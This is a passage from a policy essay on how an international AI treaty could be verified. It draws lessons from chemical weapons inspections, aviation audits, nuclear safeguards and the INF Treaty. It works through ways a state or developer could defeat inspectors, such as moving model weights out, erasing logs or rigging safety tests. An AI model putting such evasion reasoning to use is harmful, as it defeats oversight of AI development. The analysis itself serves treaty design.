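Companies declare their activities to their own government, which passes the declarations to the OPCW. For Schedule 2 chemicals, they report the amounts they made, processed, consumed, imported and exported in the past year, and their plans for the next. If plans change, the state must declare the extra activity at least five days before it begins. This requirement closely resembles the notice rule for training runs, and the chemical industry has worked under it since the 1990s.

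At a Schedule 2 plant, inspectors check that the quantities match the declaration, that nothing has gone to a forbidden use and that nobody is making Schedule 1 chemicals. They may look at storage tanks, pipes, the outside of reaction vessels and the waste treatment area, and they can take samples and read the relevant records. At a Schedule 3 plant, they see records only if the host state agrees that this would help the inspection.

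The convention also limits the number of visits. No Schedule 2 or 3 plant site receives more than two routine inspections a year. For Schedule 3 and unlisted chemicals together, the annual limit for a country is three inspections plus 5 per cent of the number of sites it has declared, up to a maximum of 20. A country with 100 such sites receives at most eight inspections a year, and the maximum of 20 applies to countries with 340 or more. In a country with 1,000 sites, inspectors would visit the average site once in 50 years. An AI agency could inspect each site far more often if its rules covered only the largest data centres, because there are few of them.

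The OPCW has about 100 inspectors, well under half the IAEA's core of 275. In 2019, the last year before the pandemic, they carried out 241 industry inspections. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put inspectors' pay at both agencies at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, compared with $500,000 to $3 million for senior engineers working on frontier AI. The OPCW also normally makes staff leave after seven years, which its director-general says makes it hard to keep the right mix of skills. An AI agency with the same pay and term limit would probably lose its best people to the companies they inspect. Funding can also be unreliable. *Chemical Security Is National Security* (Koblentz 2026) reported in October that the United States had halted its funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons.

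Member governments do much of the work. Each must ban its people and companies from doing anything the convention forbids states to do, with criminal penalties that also apply to its citizens abroad. It must report its laws to the OPCW and set up a national authority to deal with the organisation and other members. The authority's officials also accompany inspectors. In *Chemical Industry Inspections*, India's CWC National Authority tells its escort officers to clear up doubts that arise during a visit and to protect the plant's confidential information. It is awkward for the same officials to help the inspectors and protect the company, but companies might not accept foreign inspectors otherwise.

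National law can also weaken the treaty. The American law that implements the convention lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security, and it forbids sending samples abroad for analysis. The American government would presumably want at least as much control over visits to its AI laboratories.

### A challenge inspection from request to report

Routine inspections cover only declared sites. The convention also lets any member that suspects another of a breach request a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to any place on the other's territory or under its control, declared or not. The detailed rules, *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, run to 61 paragraphs and set a time limit for almost every step.

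The accusing state sends its request simultaneously to the director-general and the Executive Council, a body of 41 elected members. The request must include the name of the accused state, the point of entry (usually an airport), the type of site, the suspected breach and the information behind the suspicion. The director-general acknowledges the request within an hour. The accusing state can give the exact location later, as long as the accused state learns it at least 12 hours before the inspectors arrive at the point of entry.

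The council has 12 hours to stop the inspection. It can do so only if three-quarters of all its members (31 votes) find the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. The accuser and the accused cannot take part in the decision. If the council does nothing, the inspection goes ahead. This is very unusual in international politics, where doing nothing normally favours the accused.

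The director-general chooses the inspection team, which cannot include citizens of the accusing state or the host state. The accusing state may propose an observer. The host can refuse the observer, but the final report will record the refusal.

When the team lands, the two sides settle the perimeter, the boundary of the site. Within 36 hours of landing, the host must bring the team to the line the accuser drew or, if it objects, to a different line that encloses the whole of the original. It must propose that line within the first 24 hours. The two sides can then argue for up to 72 more hours, and if they still disagree, the host's line becomes final. The host must let inspectors inside within 108 hours of landing.

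While they wait, the inspectors watch the exits. They can photograph and log traffic, inspect departing vehicles within limits, and test air, soil and waste water in a 50-metre band around the perimeter. They cannot search people or departing private cars. The host must start recording vehicle exits within 12 hours of the team's landing.

Once inspectors are inside, the host can use managed access, the rules for hiding unrelated secrets while still showing inspectors what they need. It may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit the analysis of samples to whether listed chemicals are present. It may also let inspectors choose a set number of buildings at random instead of seeing all of them. It must make "every reasonable effort" to show that anything it hides is unrelated to the suspected breach. For instance, it could lift part of the cover on a machine or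 let an inspector look into a room from the doorway. It must allow the greatest possible access, subject to its constitution's rules on property and searches, and it cannot use secrecy to conceal a violation.

The inspection lasts up to 84 hours unless the host agrees to more. A preliminary report is due within 72 hours of the team's return, and the host sees a draft of the final report within 20 days so that it can point out confidential information. The final report gives the facts and assesses how well the host cooperated. The council then considers whether there was a breach and whether the accuser abused its right to request an inspection. If the accuser did, it may have to pay part of the cost.

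The whole process is faster at most of the sites the host has already declared. The team must reach the perimeter within 24 hours of landing and gets access after a briefing of no more than three hours.

### Why nobody has asked for one

As of July 2025, no state had ever requested a challenge inspection, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). Greengarden (2020) made the case for requesting one in *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*.

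Suspicion has been common. In February 2026, for example, *Countering Iran's Covert Chemical Weapons Program*, a memorandum from the American advocacy group FDD, gathered American and Israeli accusations against Iran and urged governments to act on them.

A defender of the convention could argue that the threat of inspection has deterred cheating, so nobody has needed to carry one out. This is hard to test, because inspections could go unused whether or not the threat works. Syria used chemical weapons after joining the convention in 2013, so the threat did not deter everyone.

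The OPCW's update describes alternatives to a formal accusation. Over the past decade the organisation has run special missions, in Syria and in countries including Germany, Malaysia, Ukraine and the United Kingdom, under other parts of the convention or decisions of its governing bodies. Members can also ask each other for an explanation, which is due within ten days. These routes are less hostile, and a country that believes it has been attacked can invite inspectors in. But they are a poor substitute when the evidence is inside a suspected violator's own factory.

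Andersson Sundén and colleagues see the obstacle as political, because states do not request challenge inspections when the violator has a powerful friend. The voting rule complicates this explanation, since a powerful friend would need 31 votes to stop an inspection. The accuser must therefore fear something that comes later, such as a deadlock over the findings or retaliation elsewhere.

The accuser also takes risks. It has to give the information behind its suspicion, which may expose a spy or a satellite's abilities. If the site is clean by the time inspectors get in, the accused has an official report in its favour. The accused can also respond by demanding access to one of the accuser's military laboratories.

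Practical preparations are incomplete too. At the end of May 2025, 51 of the 193 members had not named a point of entry for inspectors, and 107 had not told the OPCW which radio frequencies its teams could use. But the secretariat keeps training for challenge inspections and told members in the same update that it had stayed ready to conduct one, so these gaps probably explain little.

The accuser's risks, together with the gentler alternatives, seem to me the likeliest explanation, and they would be at least as strong in AI.

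Under rules like the OPCW's, a government with secret evidence of a foreign training run would have to choose between protecting its source and making its case. The OPCW's secretariat cannot start any investigation itself, according to the *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 110th Session* (2025). States have to request one, as Ukraine did in July 2025 over alleged Russian use of toxic munitions, according to a Reuters report in CBW Magazine (2025).

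### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention lacks even an unused right of inspection. It has banned germ weapons since 1975 but has no inspectorate. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) compared the treaty with the OPCW and other bodies to draw lessons for AI. The treaty's members are supposed to report each April on their laboratories, biodefence programmes and disease outbreaks, and a support unit of three full-time staff handles the paperwork. Nobody checks whether the reports are true. The Soviet Union ran a vast secret weapons programme for most of the treaty's first two decades, and defectors exposed it.

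Governments tried to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention. Experts began studying possible measures in 1991, but the United States rejected the resulting draft in 2001. Its ambassador said that a cheat could still "conceal significant efforts in legitimately undeclared facilities". Wasil and colleagues also report American concern about companies' proprietary information. AI negotiators should expect both complaints, that inspections would catch too little and reveal too much. The chemical industry, by contrast, helped to design the Chemical Weapons Convention's inspections and supported the treaty, and AI companies' support would probably matter as much.

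### A suspected training run

Suppose an AI treaty copied the chemical weapons rules word for word. State A believes that State B is training a large model on 20,000 chips at a data centre that B has never declared. At 9 a.m. on a Monday, A requests an inspection of that data centre, and B uses all the time the rules allow.

| Latest time | Step | What could vanish |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, 9 a.m. | A files its request without the exact location | If B sits on the council, it knows that inspectors are coming and can warn all its secret sites |
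| Monday, 9 p.m. | The council's time to stop the inspection runs out, and B learns the location | The operator can copy the weights elsewhere, delete the logs and start a harmless job |
| Tuesday, 9 a.m. | Inspectors land | Deletion continues |
| Tuesday, 9 p.m. | B must start recording vehicles that leave | Until now, lorries could remove equipment unrecorded |
| Wednesday, 9 p.m. | Inspectors reach the perimeter and watch the exits | Staff can still walk out with storage drives in their pockets |
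| Saturday, 9 p.m. | Inspectors enter | B may log off the computers under managed access |
| Wednesday, 9 a.m. | The 84 hours end | |

B has had 120 hours between notice and access. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. A link that carries 100 gigabits a second would move it out of the building in 160 seconds. If the operator has encrypted its logs, it can make them unreadable faster than that by destroying the key. The operator could also keep training. At the chip speed and utilisation used in the opening section, 20,000 chips would perform another 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in those five days, enough to finish a run that was nearly complete.

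The hardware is much harder to hide. Eight-chip servers weigh about 130 kg each, so 20,000 chips would come to about 325 tonnes, and B would have only a day to move them before it had to log the lorries. The power company may have months of meter readings, and a sudden fall in consumption on Monday night would look suspicious. Inspectors might therefore establish that B had an undeclared data centre, which would be a breach in itself, without learning what B had trained there.

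If B had declared the site, inspectors could enter 39 hours after the notice, but that is still far too late to save the logs. The rules on managed access also need rewriting. Logging off computers protects secrets and barely hinders the inspection of a chemical plant, but inspectors go to a data centre to examine the computers.

### How the AI proposals change the procedure

MIRI's earlier treaty draft adapts the procedure in *Article X*. The host would have to give access within 24 hours of the agency calling for an inspection. In the meantime, officials could watch the site and search people as well as vehicles on their way out, to catch drives carried out in pockets. The agency's own analysis could prompt an inspection, so no state would need to accuse another in public. Each country would face at most 20 inspections a year, though the council could change the limit.

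In other respects the draft is weaker than the chemical rules. Eight of the fifteen council members must vote for each inspection, whereas an OPCW inspection goes ahead unless 31 members vote against it. MIRI's later draft is weaker still because it requires consensus. The earlier draft also lets the inspected state approve the inspectors. The agency would keep lists of approved people, but a state could approve very few.

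A 24-hour limit does not protect digital evidence that an operator can erase in minutes. Records have to be stored elsewhere before anyone becomes suspicious, for example in sealed logs that neither the operator nor its government can alter. Andersson Sundén and colleagues therefore give priority to continuous monitoring, using data on power grids, chip exports and cloud services, and treat site visits as a backstop. They would also have unusual computing activity trigger a challenge inspection automatically, so that inspections would not depend on a state's willingness to make an accusation.

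Negotiators would have to agree on what counts as unusual and revise the definition often. They should avoid copying the chemical convention, which excludes its challenge inspection rules from the quick procedure for technical changes. Changing those rules requires a conference at which no member votes against the amendment, then ratification by every state that voted for it. Automatic triggers also depend on data about the site. A secret data centre with its own power supply and smuggled chips might never set one off, and a government that learned of it from a spy would still have to decide whether to make the accusation.

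## The case for national inspectors supervised by an international body

Supporters of the third position want each country to inspect its own AI developers. A national authority would license the developers, visit their data centres and test their models. An international body would write the standards and audit the national authorities, and its staff would rarely need to enter a laboratory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, foreign inspectors visit factories themselves, escorted by officials of the host country.

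The main argument for national inspectors is secrecy. An inspector who can judge whether a frontier model is safe will probably learn something about how to build one, so developers would much prefer inspectors who work for their own government. A national authority also has powers that an international agency would struggle to obtain. It can enter premises under domestic law, fine a company and stop a release the same day.

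### Certifying countries instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) gives the most detailed version of this design. It proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries and leave the oversight of companies to national regulators. To earn a certificate, a country would have to write the minimum standards into its law and show that it can enforce them.

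The standards they sketch add an approval step to the notice rule by requiring licences. A developer would need a licence for any model trained with more than about 10²⁴ FLOP, and would have to describe the training method, data and hardware to its regulator in advance. The company would need a separate licence, which would depend on its security and record. Data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips would also need licences, and could not sell computing to an unlicensed developer.

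The scheme would be enforced through trade. Certified countries would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries chips. Trager and colleagues suggest making these bans a condition of certification. Normally, each state hopes that another will punish a violator, because punishment also hurts the state that imposes it. Under this rule, a country that kept trading with the violator would risk losing its own certificate, so the punishment would go ahead unless governments acted together to prevent it. Trager and colleagues admit a drawback: if one large market left, others could follow one after another.

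The import ban would also be hard to apply. A regulator can recognise an aircraft from an uncertified country when its pilot asks to land, but a car part designed with an uncertified model looks like any other car part. This problem has grown since 2023, as engineers now use AI for a great deal of their work. Bans on AI services and chip sales would be far easier to apply. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) also considers import restrictions, but alongside a reward for states that take part, which could get access to AI technology or computing resources.

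For states too small to run a competent regulator, the new organisation would inspect companies directly, on request. Trager and colleagues support this by citing Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, who compared his agency to a lift inspection company. A sign saying that the building's owner had checked the lift would not inspire the same confidence. But the comparison applies equally to the United States and China, which would inspect their own companies under this design.

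National inspections don't fully solve the secrecy problem, because whoever writes the standards has to know what the latest methods can do. Suppose a developer finds a way to train the same model with a tenth of the compute. The threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP should then fall to 10²³, but explaining why would reveal to rivals that the method exists. Trager and colleagues would let a government recommend a standard without giving its technical reasons, much as governments pass intelligence to the IAEA without revealing their sources. Other governments might well suspect that the recommending government was trying to help its own companies.

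### How aviation audits work

The closest working model is the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency that sets minimum safety standards for international flight. ICAO audits the government authorities that oversee airlines, not the airlines themselves, and by January 2025 its audits had covered 187 of its 193 member states.

They work through a standard list of questions, 790 of them in the edition in use from 2022 to 2024. Each question belongs to one of eight areas of aviation and to one of eight "critical elements" of oversight. These elements begin with having an aviation law and end with making licence holders fix what is wrong. A country's score is the share of relevant questions on which it satisfies the auditors:

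score = satisfactory answers ÷ applicable questions × 100

If 750 questions apply to a country and the auditors accept its evidence on 600, it scores 80 per cent. ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach* gives these averages for 159 countries:

| Audit area | 2014 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Legislation | 67.3% | 78.8% |
| Organisation of the authority | 62.2% | 73.8% |
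| Personnel licensing and training | 69.6% | 74.5% |
| Aircraft operations | 64.9% | 71.9% |
| Airworthiness | 74.5% | 82.5% |
| Accident investigation | 53.5% | 56.1% |
| Air navigation services | 56.9% | 66.4% |
| Aerodromes | 60.1% | 66.4% |

Governments do better at writing rules than at applying them. At the end of 2024 their average score was 78 per cent for having an adequate aviation law, 63 per cent for keeping licence holders under surveillance and 57 per cent for resolving safety problems. An AI body should expect the same pattern, and a certificate based on the overall score would hide it. Every question also counts equally, so in the example above, failing the most important one would lower a country's overall score by about an eighth of a percentage point. ICAO compensates by scoring the most urgent questions separately. It also declares a "significant safety concern" when a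 government lets someone operate below the minimum standards and so creates an immediate risk.

Flying has become much safer since the audits began in 1999. ICAO gives part of the credit to the audits and part to better technology, but their effects are hard to separate. The audits are also slow. ICAO carried out 36 in the three years to 2024, not counting narrower checks, and at that pace it would need about 16 years to audit every member once. It postponed ten activities at the request of the countries concerned. Results also go out of date. Among countries with repeat audits in the past decade, 50 scores rose, by an average of 21 points, and 39 fell, by an average of 15. An AI certificate would need renewing at least yearly because AI capabilities change so quickly.

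An AI scorecard could draw on existing attempts. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) sorts countries into five tiers, and the top tier requires rules for AI agents, human oversight, traceable behaviour and some regulatory action on record. The paper's criteria for cross-border cooperation include joint investigations with other countries since 2024. Such a scorecard can show that a regulator has acted, but it gives little evidence of how well.

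### What a bad rating costs

ICAO informs its members of a significant safety concern but cannot ground anyone itself, so the members decide what to do. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) runs its own assessment of whether other governments meet ICAO's standards, as its *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* describes. A country that fails drops to Category 2.

Thailand shows how much this can hurt. ICAO put a red flag against the country on its website in June 2015, and the FAA downgraded it later that year, citing among other things a shortage of technical officers. Thai airlines could not start or expand flights to the United States. The government set up a command centre, brought in experts from a subsidiary of the British regulator and began recertifying its international airlines, according to a timeline from the Thai regulator, CAAT (2017). ICAO was satisfied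 in 2017, but the FAA did not restore the top rating until April 2025, according to Reuters' *US reinstates Thailand's top aviation safety rating* (2025).

The penalty can also be milder. When the United States downgraded Mexico's aviation safety rating in 2021, Mexican airlines kept their existing routes but could not add new ones, and American airlines could no longer sell seats on Mexican flights under their own names, according to the FAA's *Federal Aviation Administration Announces Results of Mexico's Safety Assessment* (2021).

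After invading Ukraine in 2022, Russia put leased foreign aircraft on its own register while they were still on Bermuda's. The Chicago Convention, the treaty behind ICAO, does not allow an aircraft to be validly registered in two states, as ICAO (2022) pointed out. The FAA (2022) downgraded Russia in April, but this took away very little because the United States had already closed its airspace to Russian aircraft. ICAO posted a significant safety concern in June. Russia did not give way. It was still raising the matter in a paper it submitted to ICAO (2025), and in September 2026 BCAA's *Bermuda Aircraft Registry* (2026) still listed aircraft with Russian airlines that carried both registrations.

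A bad rating therefore works best on a country that wants access to a market and has not already lost it, as Thailand wanted access to American airports. In AI, the countries that most need watching are also the biggest suppliers. Many governments could not do without American models, so they would be slow to withdraw a certificate from the United States.

### Two regional nuclear inspectorates

Nuclear safeguards offer a different model, in which a regional body inspects and the IAEA checks its work. Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, has had inspectors since the late 1950s. They work for the European Commission and check civil nuclear material in every EU country, including France, which has nuclear weapons. The Commission can also punish companies directly. In 1990 it put a German fuel manufacturer under outside administration after the company exported uranium without reporting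 it.

When Euratom's members without nuclear weapons accepted IAEA safeguards in the 1970s, they did not want two sets of inspectors counting the same fuel. Their agreement lets IAEA inspectors do part of their work by observing Euratom's inspections, but the IAEA keeps the right to take its own measurements and must reach its own conclusions. In 1992 the two bodies agreed to share equipment and to stop assigning two inspectors to tasks that one could do.

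Argentina and Brazil had both secretly developed uranium enrichment and were both outside the NPT when they created a joint agency, ABACC, in 1991. Inspectors from each country check the other's plants. The IAEA also inspects them, under an agreement with both countries and ABACC. To protect industrial secrets, Brazil put panels around the centrifuges at its Resende enrichment plant. After a dispute in 2004, the IAEA accepted a way of verifying the plant without seeing the centrifuges in full.

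Euratom and ABACC inspections are both stricter than jurisdictional certification. A Euratom inspector does not answer to the government of the country where the plant is located, an ABACC inspector comes from the neighbouring country, and the IAEA can check both agencies' figures with its own instruments. An AI body that only audited national regulators would have to take their findings about particular models largely on trust.

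### A treaty built on safety institutes

Several governments have created AI safety or security institutes, public bodies that test advanced models and study their risks. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a Conditional AI Safety Treaty that would rely on these institutes. The treaty would set a compute threshold above which development requires close oversight. Auditors would examine the model and the developer's information security and risk management. An international network of the institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if it found the risks unacceptable.

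This arrangement covers the testing and security rules well and needs no large new agency at the start. It also goes beyond certification, because the network could stop a particular project.

Sensitive tests complicate this arrangement, because auditors of the most serious risks may need to see a model's weights and internal calculations, or to retrain it, and may need security clearances. Scholefield and colleagues note that institutes may be able to run such tests only on models from their own country. Other institutes would then have to recognise the results, and countries without an institute could use a regional one. If only American institutes can fully test American models, the network would need American evidence to pause one. Scholefield and colleagues also quote the British institute's warning that evaluations cannot yet work as a "certification" that a system is safe.

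### What national authorities can do today

The European AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. The act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a systemic risk, and its developer must notify the Commission, assess the risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate models directly or through experts it appoints, and request access to a model, including its source code. It can order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine it up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Because the act applies to anyone who sells in the EU, these powers cover American and Chinese developers. The EU is therefore a partial test of Trager and colleagues' idea that access to a market can enforce safety rules abroad,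 although the Commission assesses the model rather than the country it came from. The act doesn't cover AI that is exclusively for military or national security use.

The UK AI Security Institute is a research body inside a government department. It has considerable technical skill and tests leading models before release, but it relies on developers to give it access. Its joint tests with its American counterpart, on OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are an early example of two authorities examining the same models.

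The United States has moved from voluntary requests to something close to licensing advanced AI models. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) treats the result as licensing in practice. The American government can therefore make a leading developer withdraw a model, but it relies so much on discretion that foreign auditors would find its decisions hard to judge, because they would have few written criteria to compare them with.

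On 29 September President Trump also signed a one-page accord with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. It calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary, so the companies decide how much the auditors see.

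China controls public release more formally. Under rules from 2023, a company that offers the public a generative AI service able to influence opinion must pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China. Much of that assessment concerns political content. The rules do not cover models that a company uses only internally or does not offer to the public in China, and the testing rule has the same gap for internal use. In early 2025 China had no official national safety institute, but Scholefield and colleagues cite research that found five Chinese institutions that together did similar work. The Chinese government would first have to specify which of them an international body should audit.

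### Evaluators inside the company

Dario Amodei's proposals would give national oversight a permanent presence in AI laboratories. In an essay earlier in the autumn, he asked companies to accept "embedded evaluators with employee-like access". In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026) made this one of five principles for American legislation. The others are mandatory risk assessments, testing and auditing, limits on how fast AI may be used to build better AI, and a slower pace at the frontier generally. Under these principles, the government could block risky training, and companies would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic has voluntarily begun working with embedded evaluators.

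An inspector based at the company could notice things that a test before release would miss. If engineers start using an untested model to write research code, or the security team drops a precaution to meet a deadline, an inspector with a staff login has a reasonable chance of finding out. A limit on the speed of AI self-improvement would be almost impossible to check any other way, since the work takes place entirely inside the company.

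The weak point is independence, because an evaluator whom the company selects, pays and can dismiss is in roughly the position of an employee. A law could fix this by having the national authority appoint evaluators and move them between companies every year or two, but it would not make them international. Amodei wants to cooperate with China on safety, but he also wants to keep export controls and stop authoritarian states from building AI first, which is hard to reconcile with having a Chinese evaluator at Anthropic. At best, other countries would get only the evaluators' conclusions.

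### When the authority protects its own champion

Suppose a country's leading developer finishes a model, and the national authority finds that it gives dangerous help with biological weapons. The finance ministry has counted on the release, and a foreign rival is about to launch something similar. The authority repeats the test with easier questions and passes the model. Two years later, international auditors find a good law, trained staff and a documented procedure, and the country scores 85 per cent. An audit of the aviation type might not expose the false pass, because it assesses whether a state is capable of oversight, as ICAO's *Report on the Evolution of the USOAP CMA* explains.

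Aviation has had a case like this, which can be explained without assuming fraud. The FAA had let Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX, and two of the aircraft crashed within five months, killing 346 people. After the second crash, in March 2019, China grounded the aircraft within a day, the EU a day later, and the FAA the day after that. The FAA cleared the aircraft to fly again in November 2020, but the European regulator finished its own review before agreeing two months later. Other regulators protected passengers abroad because they were willing to stop taking the FAA's word and had the technical staff to do so.

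An AI treaty could arrange that second opinion in advance. The cheapest way is to send observers, as the IAEA does with Euratom. A foreign official would watch the national inspectors run their test but never handle the model. This would make it harder to swap in easier questions, but it would not reveal that the developer had supplied a weaker model for the test. A determined authority could also run the real test before the observer arrived.

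Joint inspection teams would let other countries see more than supervision alone would. In a team modelled on ABACC, the Brazilian-Argentine nuclear inspection agency, half the inspectors at an American laboratory might come from other countries' institutes, and they would help choose the tests and read the results. They would also learn more about the model, which national inspection was meant to prevent. Countries that already share intelligence might accept this among themselves, but the United States and China would not accept it easily.

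Re-testing looks the most promising, provided that a second institute can run its tests on the developer's premises without taking anything away. It also needs to cover nearly every model. If a country's developers declare 20 models a year and the national authority wrongly passes one, an outside institute that re-tests five at random has a 25 per cent chance of picking it. With three false passes, the chance of picking at least one rises to about 60 per cent, but a government protecting a favoured developer may need only one false pass. There are few enough frontier models that the institutes could re-test all of them, whereas the OPCW could never inspect every chemical plant. The treaty would also need a rule for when two institutes disagree. The simplest would delay the release until a third had run the test, so that the home authority could not settle the matter alone.

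All of these remedies assume that the authority has declared the model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) expects governments to be involved in major future AI projects and treats states as the main threat, with potentially billions of dollars to spend on evading verification. If a state cheats, its national inspectors work for the government that is breaking the agreement. Trager and colleagues avoid this problem by limiting their scheme to civilian AI, which excludes systems that a government builds for military, intelligence or similarly sensitive work. A government could therefore exempt its leading developer by moving the project into its defence ministry, where neither the national inspectors nor the body that audits them would have any right to inspect it.

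## The case for direct verification between the United States and China

Supporters of direct verification want each country's developers to be inspected by its main rival, the government with the strongest reason to find a violation. American inspectors would check Chinese developers, Chinese inspectors would check American ones, and other countries would join later or not at all. MIRI's two-member council comes close to this, although its draft is open to other states. Wagman (2026) argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that the two countries do not need goodwill, provided they set shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. The United States and the Soviet Union had little goodwill in 1987, when they agreed to let each other's inspectors live beside their missile factories.

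### Thirty inspectors at each factory gate

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, signed that December, banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km. The two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles in three years, with the other side's inspectors watching. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the treaty was their first arms treaty with intrusive inspections and extensive data exchanges.

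Each side also had to check that the other built no new missiles. The Soviet factory at Votkinsk, near the Urals, had assembled the banned SS-20 and continued to assemble a permitted intercontinental missile, the SS-25, whose first stage looked much the same from outside. The treaty therefore let up to 30 Americans live beside the factory for 13 years and check what came out. Thirty Soviet inspectors moved to Utah to watch the gates of the Hercules plant, which had made American Pershing II missiles. They examined every departing vehicle that was long enough to hold a banned missile, as The Moscow Times' *How 2 Cold War Foes Implemented the INF Treaty* describes. At Votkinsk, the Americans could have eight missile canisters a year opened. Neither side could walk through the other's factory or read its drawings.

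The arrangement sometimes had problems. In March 1990, the Votkinsk plant shipped unscanned missiles while the two governments were still arguing over how a new American X-ray machine would work. They settled the dispute, and the inspectors stayed.

The INF Treaty gave each side a quota of short-notice inspections at the bases and support sites that the other had listed: 20 a year for the first three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the last five. Inspectors named the site only after landing. The host then had an hour to freeze movements there and nine hours to get the inspectors there. In an OPCW challenge inspection, the host can take up to 108 hours after inspectors land to let them in. The INF rules were faster partly because they covered only listed sites. American negotiators had proposed inspections anywhere at any time, but backed away in 1987 once the Soviet side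 seemed ready to accept, because American officials did not want Soviet inspectors roaming American weapons plants.

The treaty also protected national technical means, a state's own intelligence tools, such as satellites. Neither side could interfere with them or hide missiles from them. Six times a year, the United States could ask the Soviet Union to open the roofs of the SS-25 shelters at a base and leave the missiles visible to satellites. All ten non-interference clauses and all seven bans on concealment that Andersson Sundén and colleagues found in their data come from bilateral treaties. The researchers suggest that a multilateral AI treaty should copy these provisions, which would be new.

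An inspection quota works for missiles because a missile hidden in March is probably still there in September, whereas a training run may last only a few months. Suppose each country declares 40 large data centres, the other makes 20 visits a year to sites picked at random, and a banned run lasts 100 days. About 5.5 visits fall within that period, and the chance that at least one goes to the right site is 1 − (39/40)^5.5, or about 13 per cent. Resident inspectors would do far better, but they would need to be inside the data centre. Inspectors can monitor a missile factory from its gate because missiles have to leave by road or rail. A model can leave by cable, and a developer that uses it only in-house never sends it out, so inspectors at the gate would learn very little.

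### Measuring each other's explosions

Even with access, two governments can disagree about what an instrument shows. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but they did not bring the treaty into force. In the 1980s the Reagan administration said the Soviet Union had probably broken the limit.

Much of the dispute was about how the rock under a test site affects seismic readings. Seismologists estimate the size of an explosion from its seismic magnitude, which rises by roughly 0.8 for each tenfold increase in size. The rock under the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan carries seismic waves better than the rock in Nevada, so the same explosion registered about 0.4 higher at the Soviet site. An analyst who applied the Nevada formula without correction would overestimate Soviet tests by a factor of 10^(0.4/0.8), or about three, and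 mistake a legal 150-kiloton test for one of about 470 kilotons. American analysts did apply a correction, but they disagreed about how large it should be.

Soviet officials preferred to measure the size of nuclear tests with seismology, but the American government preferred to have technicians lower a cable into a hole beside the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable as it spreads, and the rate at which the cable shortens gives the size of the explosion. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, each side measured one of the other's tests, in Nevada on 17 August and in Kazakhstan on 14 September, to compare the two methods on the same explosions. In 1990 the two governments signed a protocol that allowed on-site measurement of larger tests, and the treaty finally took effect.

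The experiment gave both governments known explosions to check their instruments against and some practice in hosting the other side's technicians, though it could not show whether earlier Soviet tests had been legal. An AI version could start before any treaty exists and would not need a real frontier model. Engineers from both countries could attach the same meters to one cluster in each country, run an agreed mixture of permitted and forbidden jobs, and count how many each team recognised.

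War on the Rocks draws a warning from the 1963 test-ban talks. The negotiators failed to agree on a complete ban and signed a treaty that left out underground tests, the kind that needed intrusive inspection. An AI agreement could similarly cover only what satellites can see and leave out what happens inside laboratories.

### What the arms control database can show

The INF Treaty and the test measurements are two successes from a single rivalry. For a broader view, researchers have used the Alva Myrdal Centre's database at Uppsala University in Sweden, which covers arms control agreements since 1817. In April 2026, about 60 professionals, early-career researchers and students spent two days searching its data for lessons for AI.

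*Who Watches?*, by Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, sorts 99 verification mechanisms from 31 agreements made between 1959 and 2015 by the number of parties and by who inspects. In bilateral agreements, the parties did the inspecting themselves in 58 of 61 cases. In multilateral agreements, a body created by the treaty did it in 26 per cent of cases and an existing outside body in 21 per cent. Institutions ran about a fifth of all the mechanisms but nine of the 13 that involved challenges. Andersson Sundén and colleagues used the same 99 mechanisms but count 33 treaties rather than 31.

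The two teams gave different advice based on nearly identical figures. Andersson Sundén and colleagues conclude that bilateral exchanges will be insufficient. Chennery and colleagues recommend starting with bilateral government oversight of laboratories and preparing an international inspectorate for the long term. The figures don't show which advice is better, because two countries that sign a treaty can be expected to carry out the inspections themselves.

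*Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026) scores the strength of the checks in 31 agreements from 0 to 100, based on six variables: the number of mechanisms, the depth of access, the independence of the inspectors, whether inspections start automatically, provisions on national technical means, and how many phases of a weapon's life the checks cover. The number of mechanisms and the depth of access carry the most weight.

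| Agreement | Parties | Score |
|---|---|---|
| START I (long-range nuclear weapons) | United States and Soviet Union | 58.7 |
| New START | United States and Russia | 56.8 |
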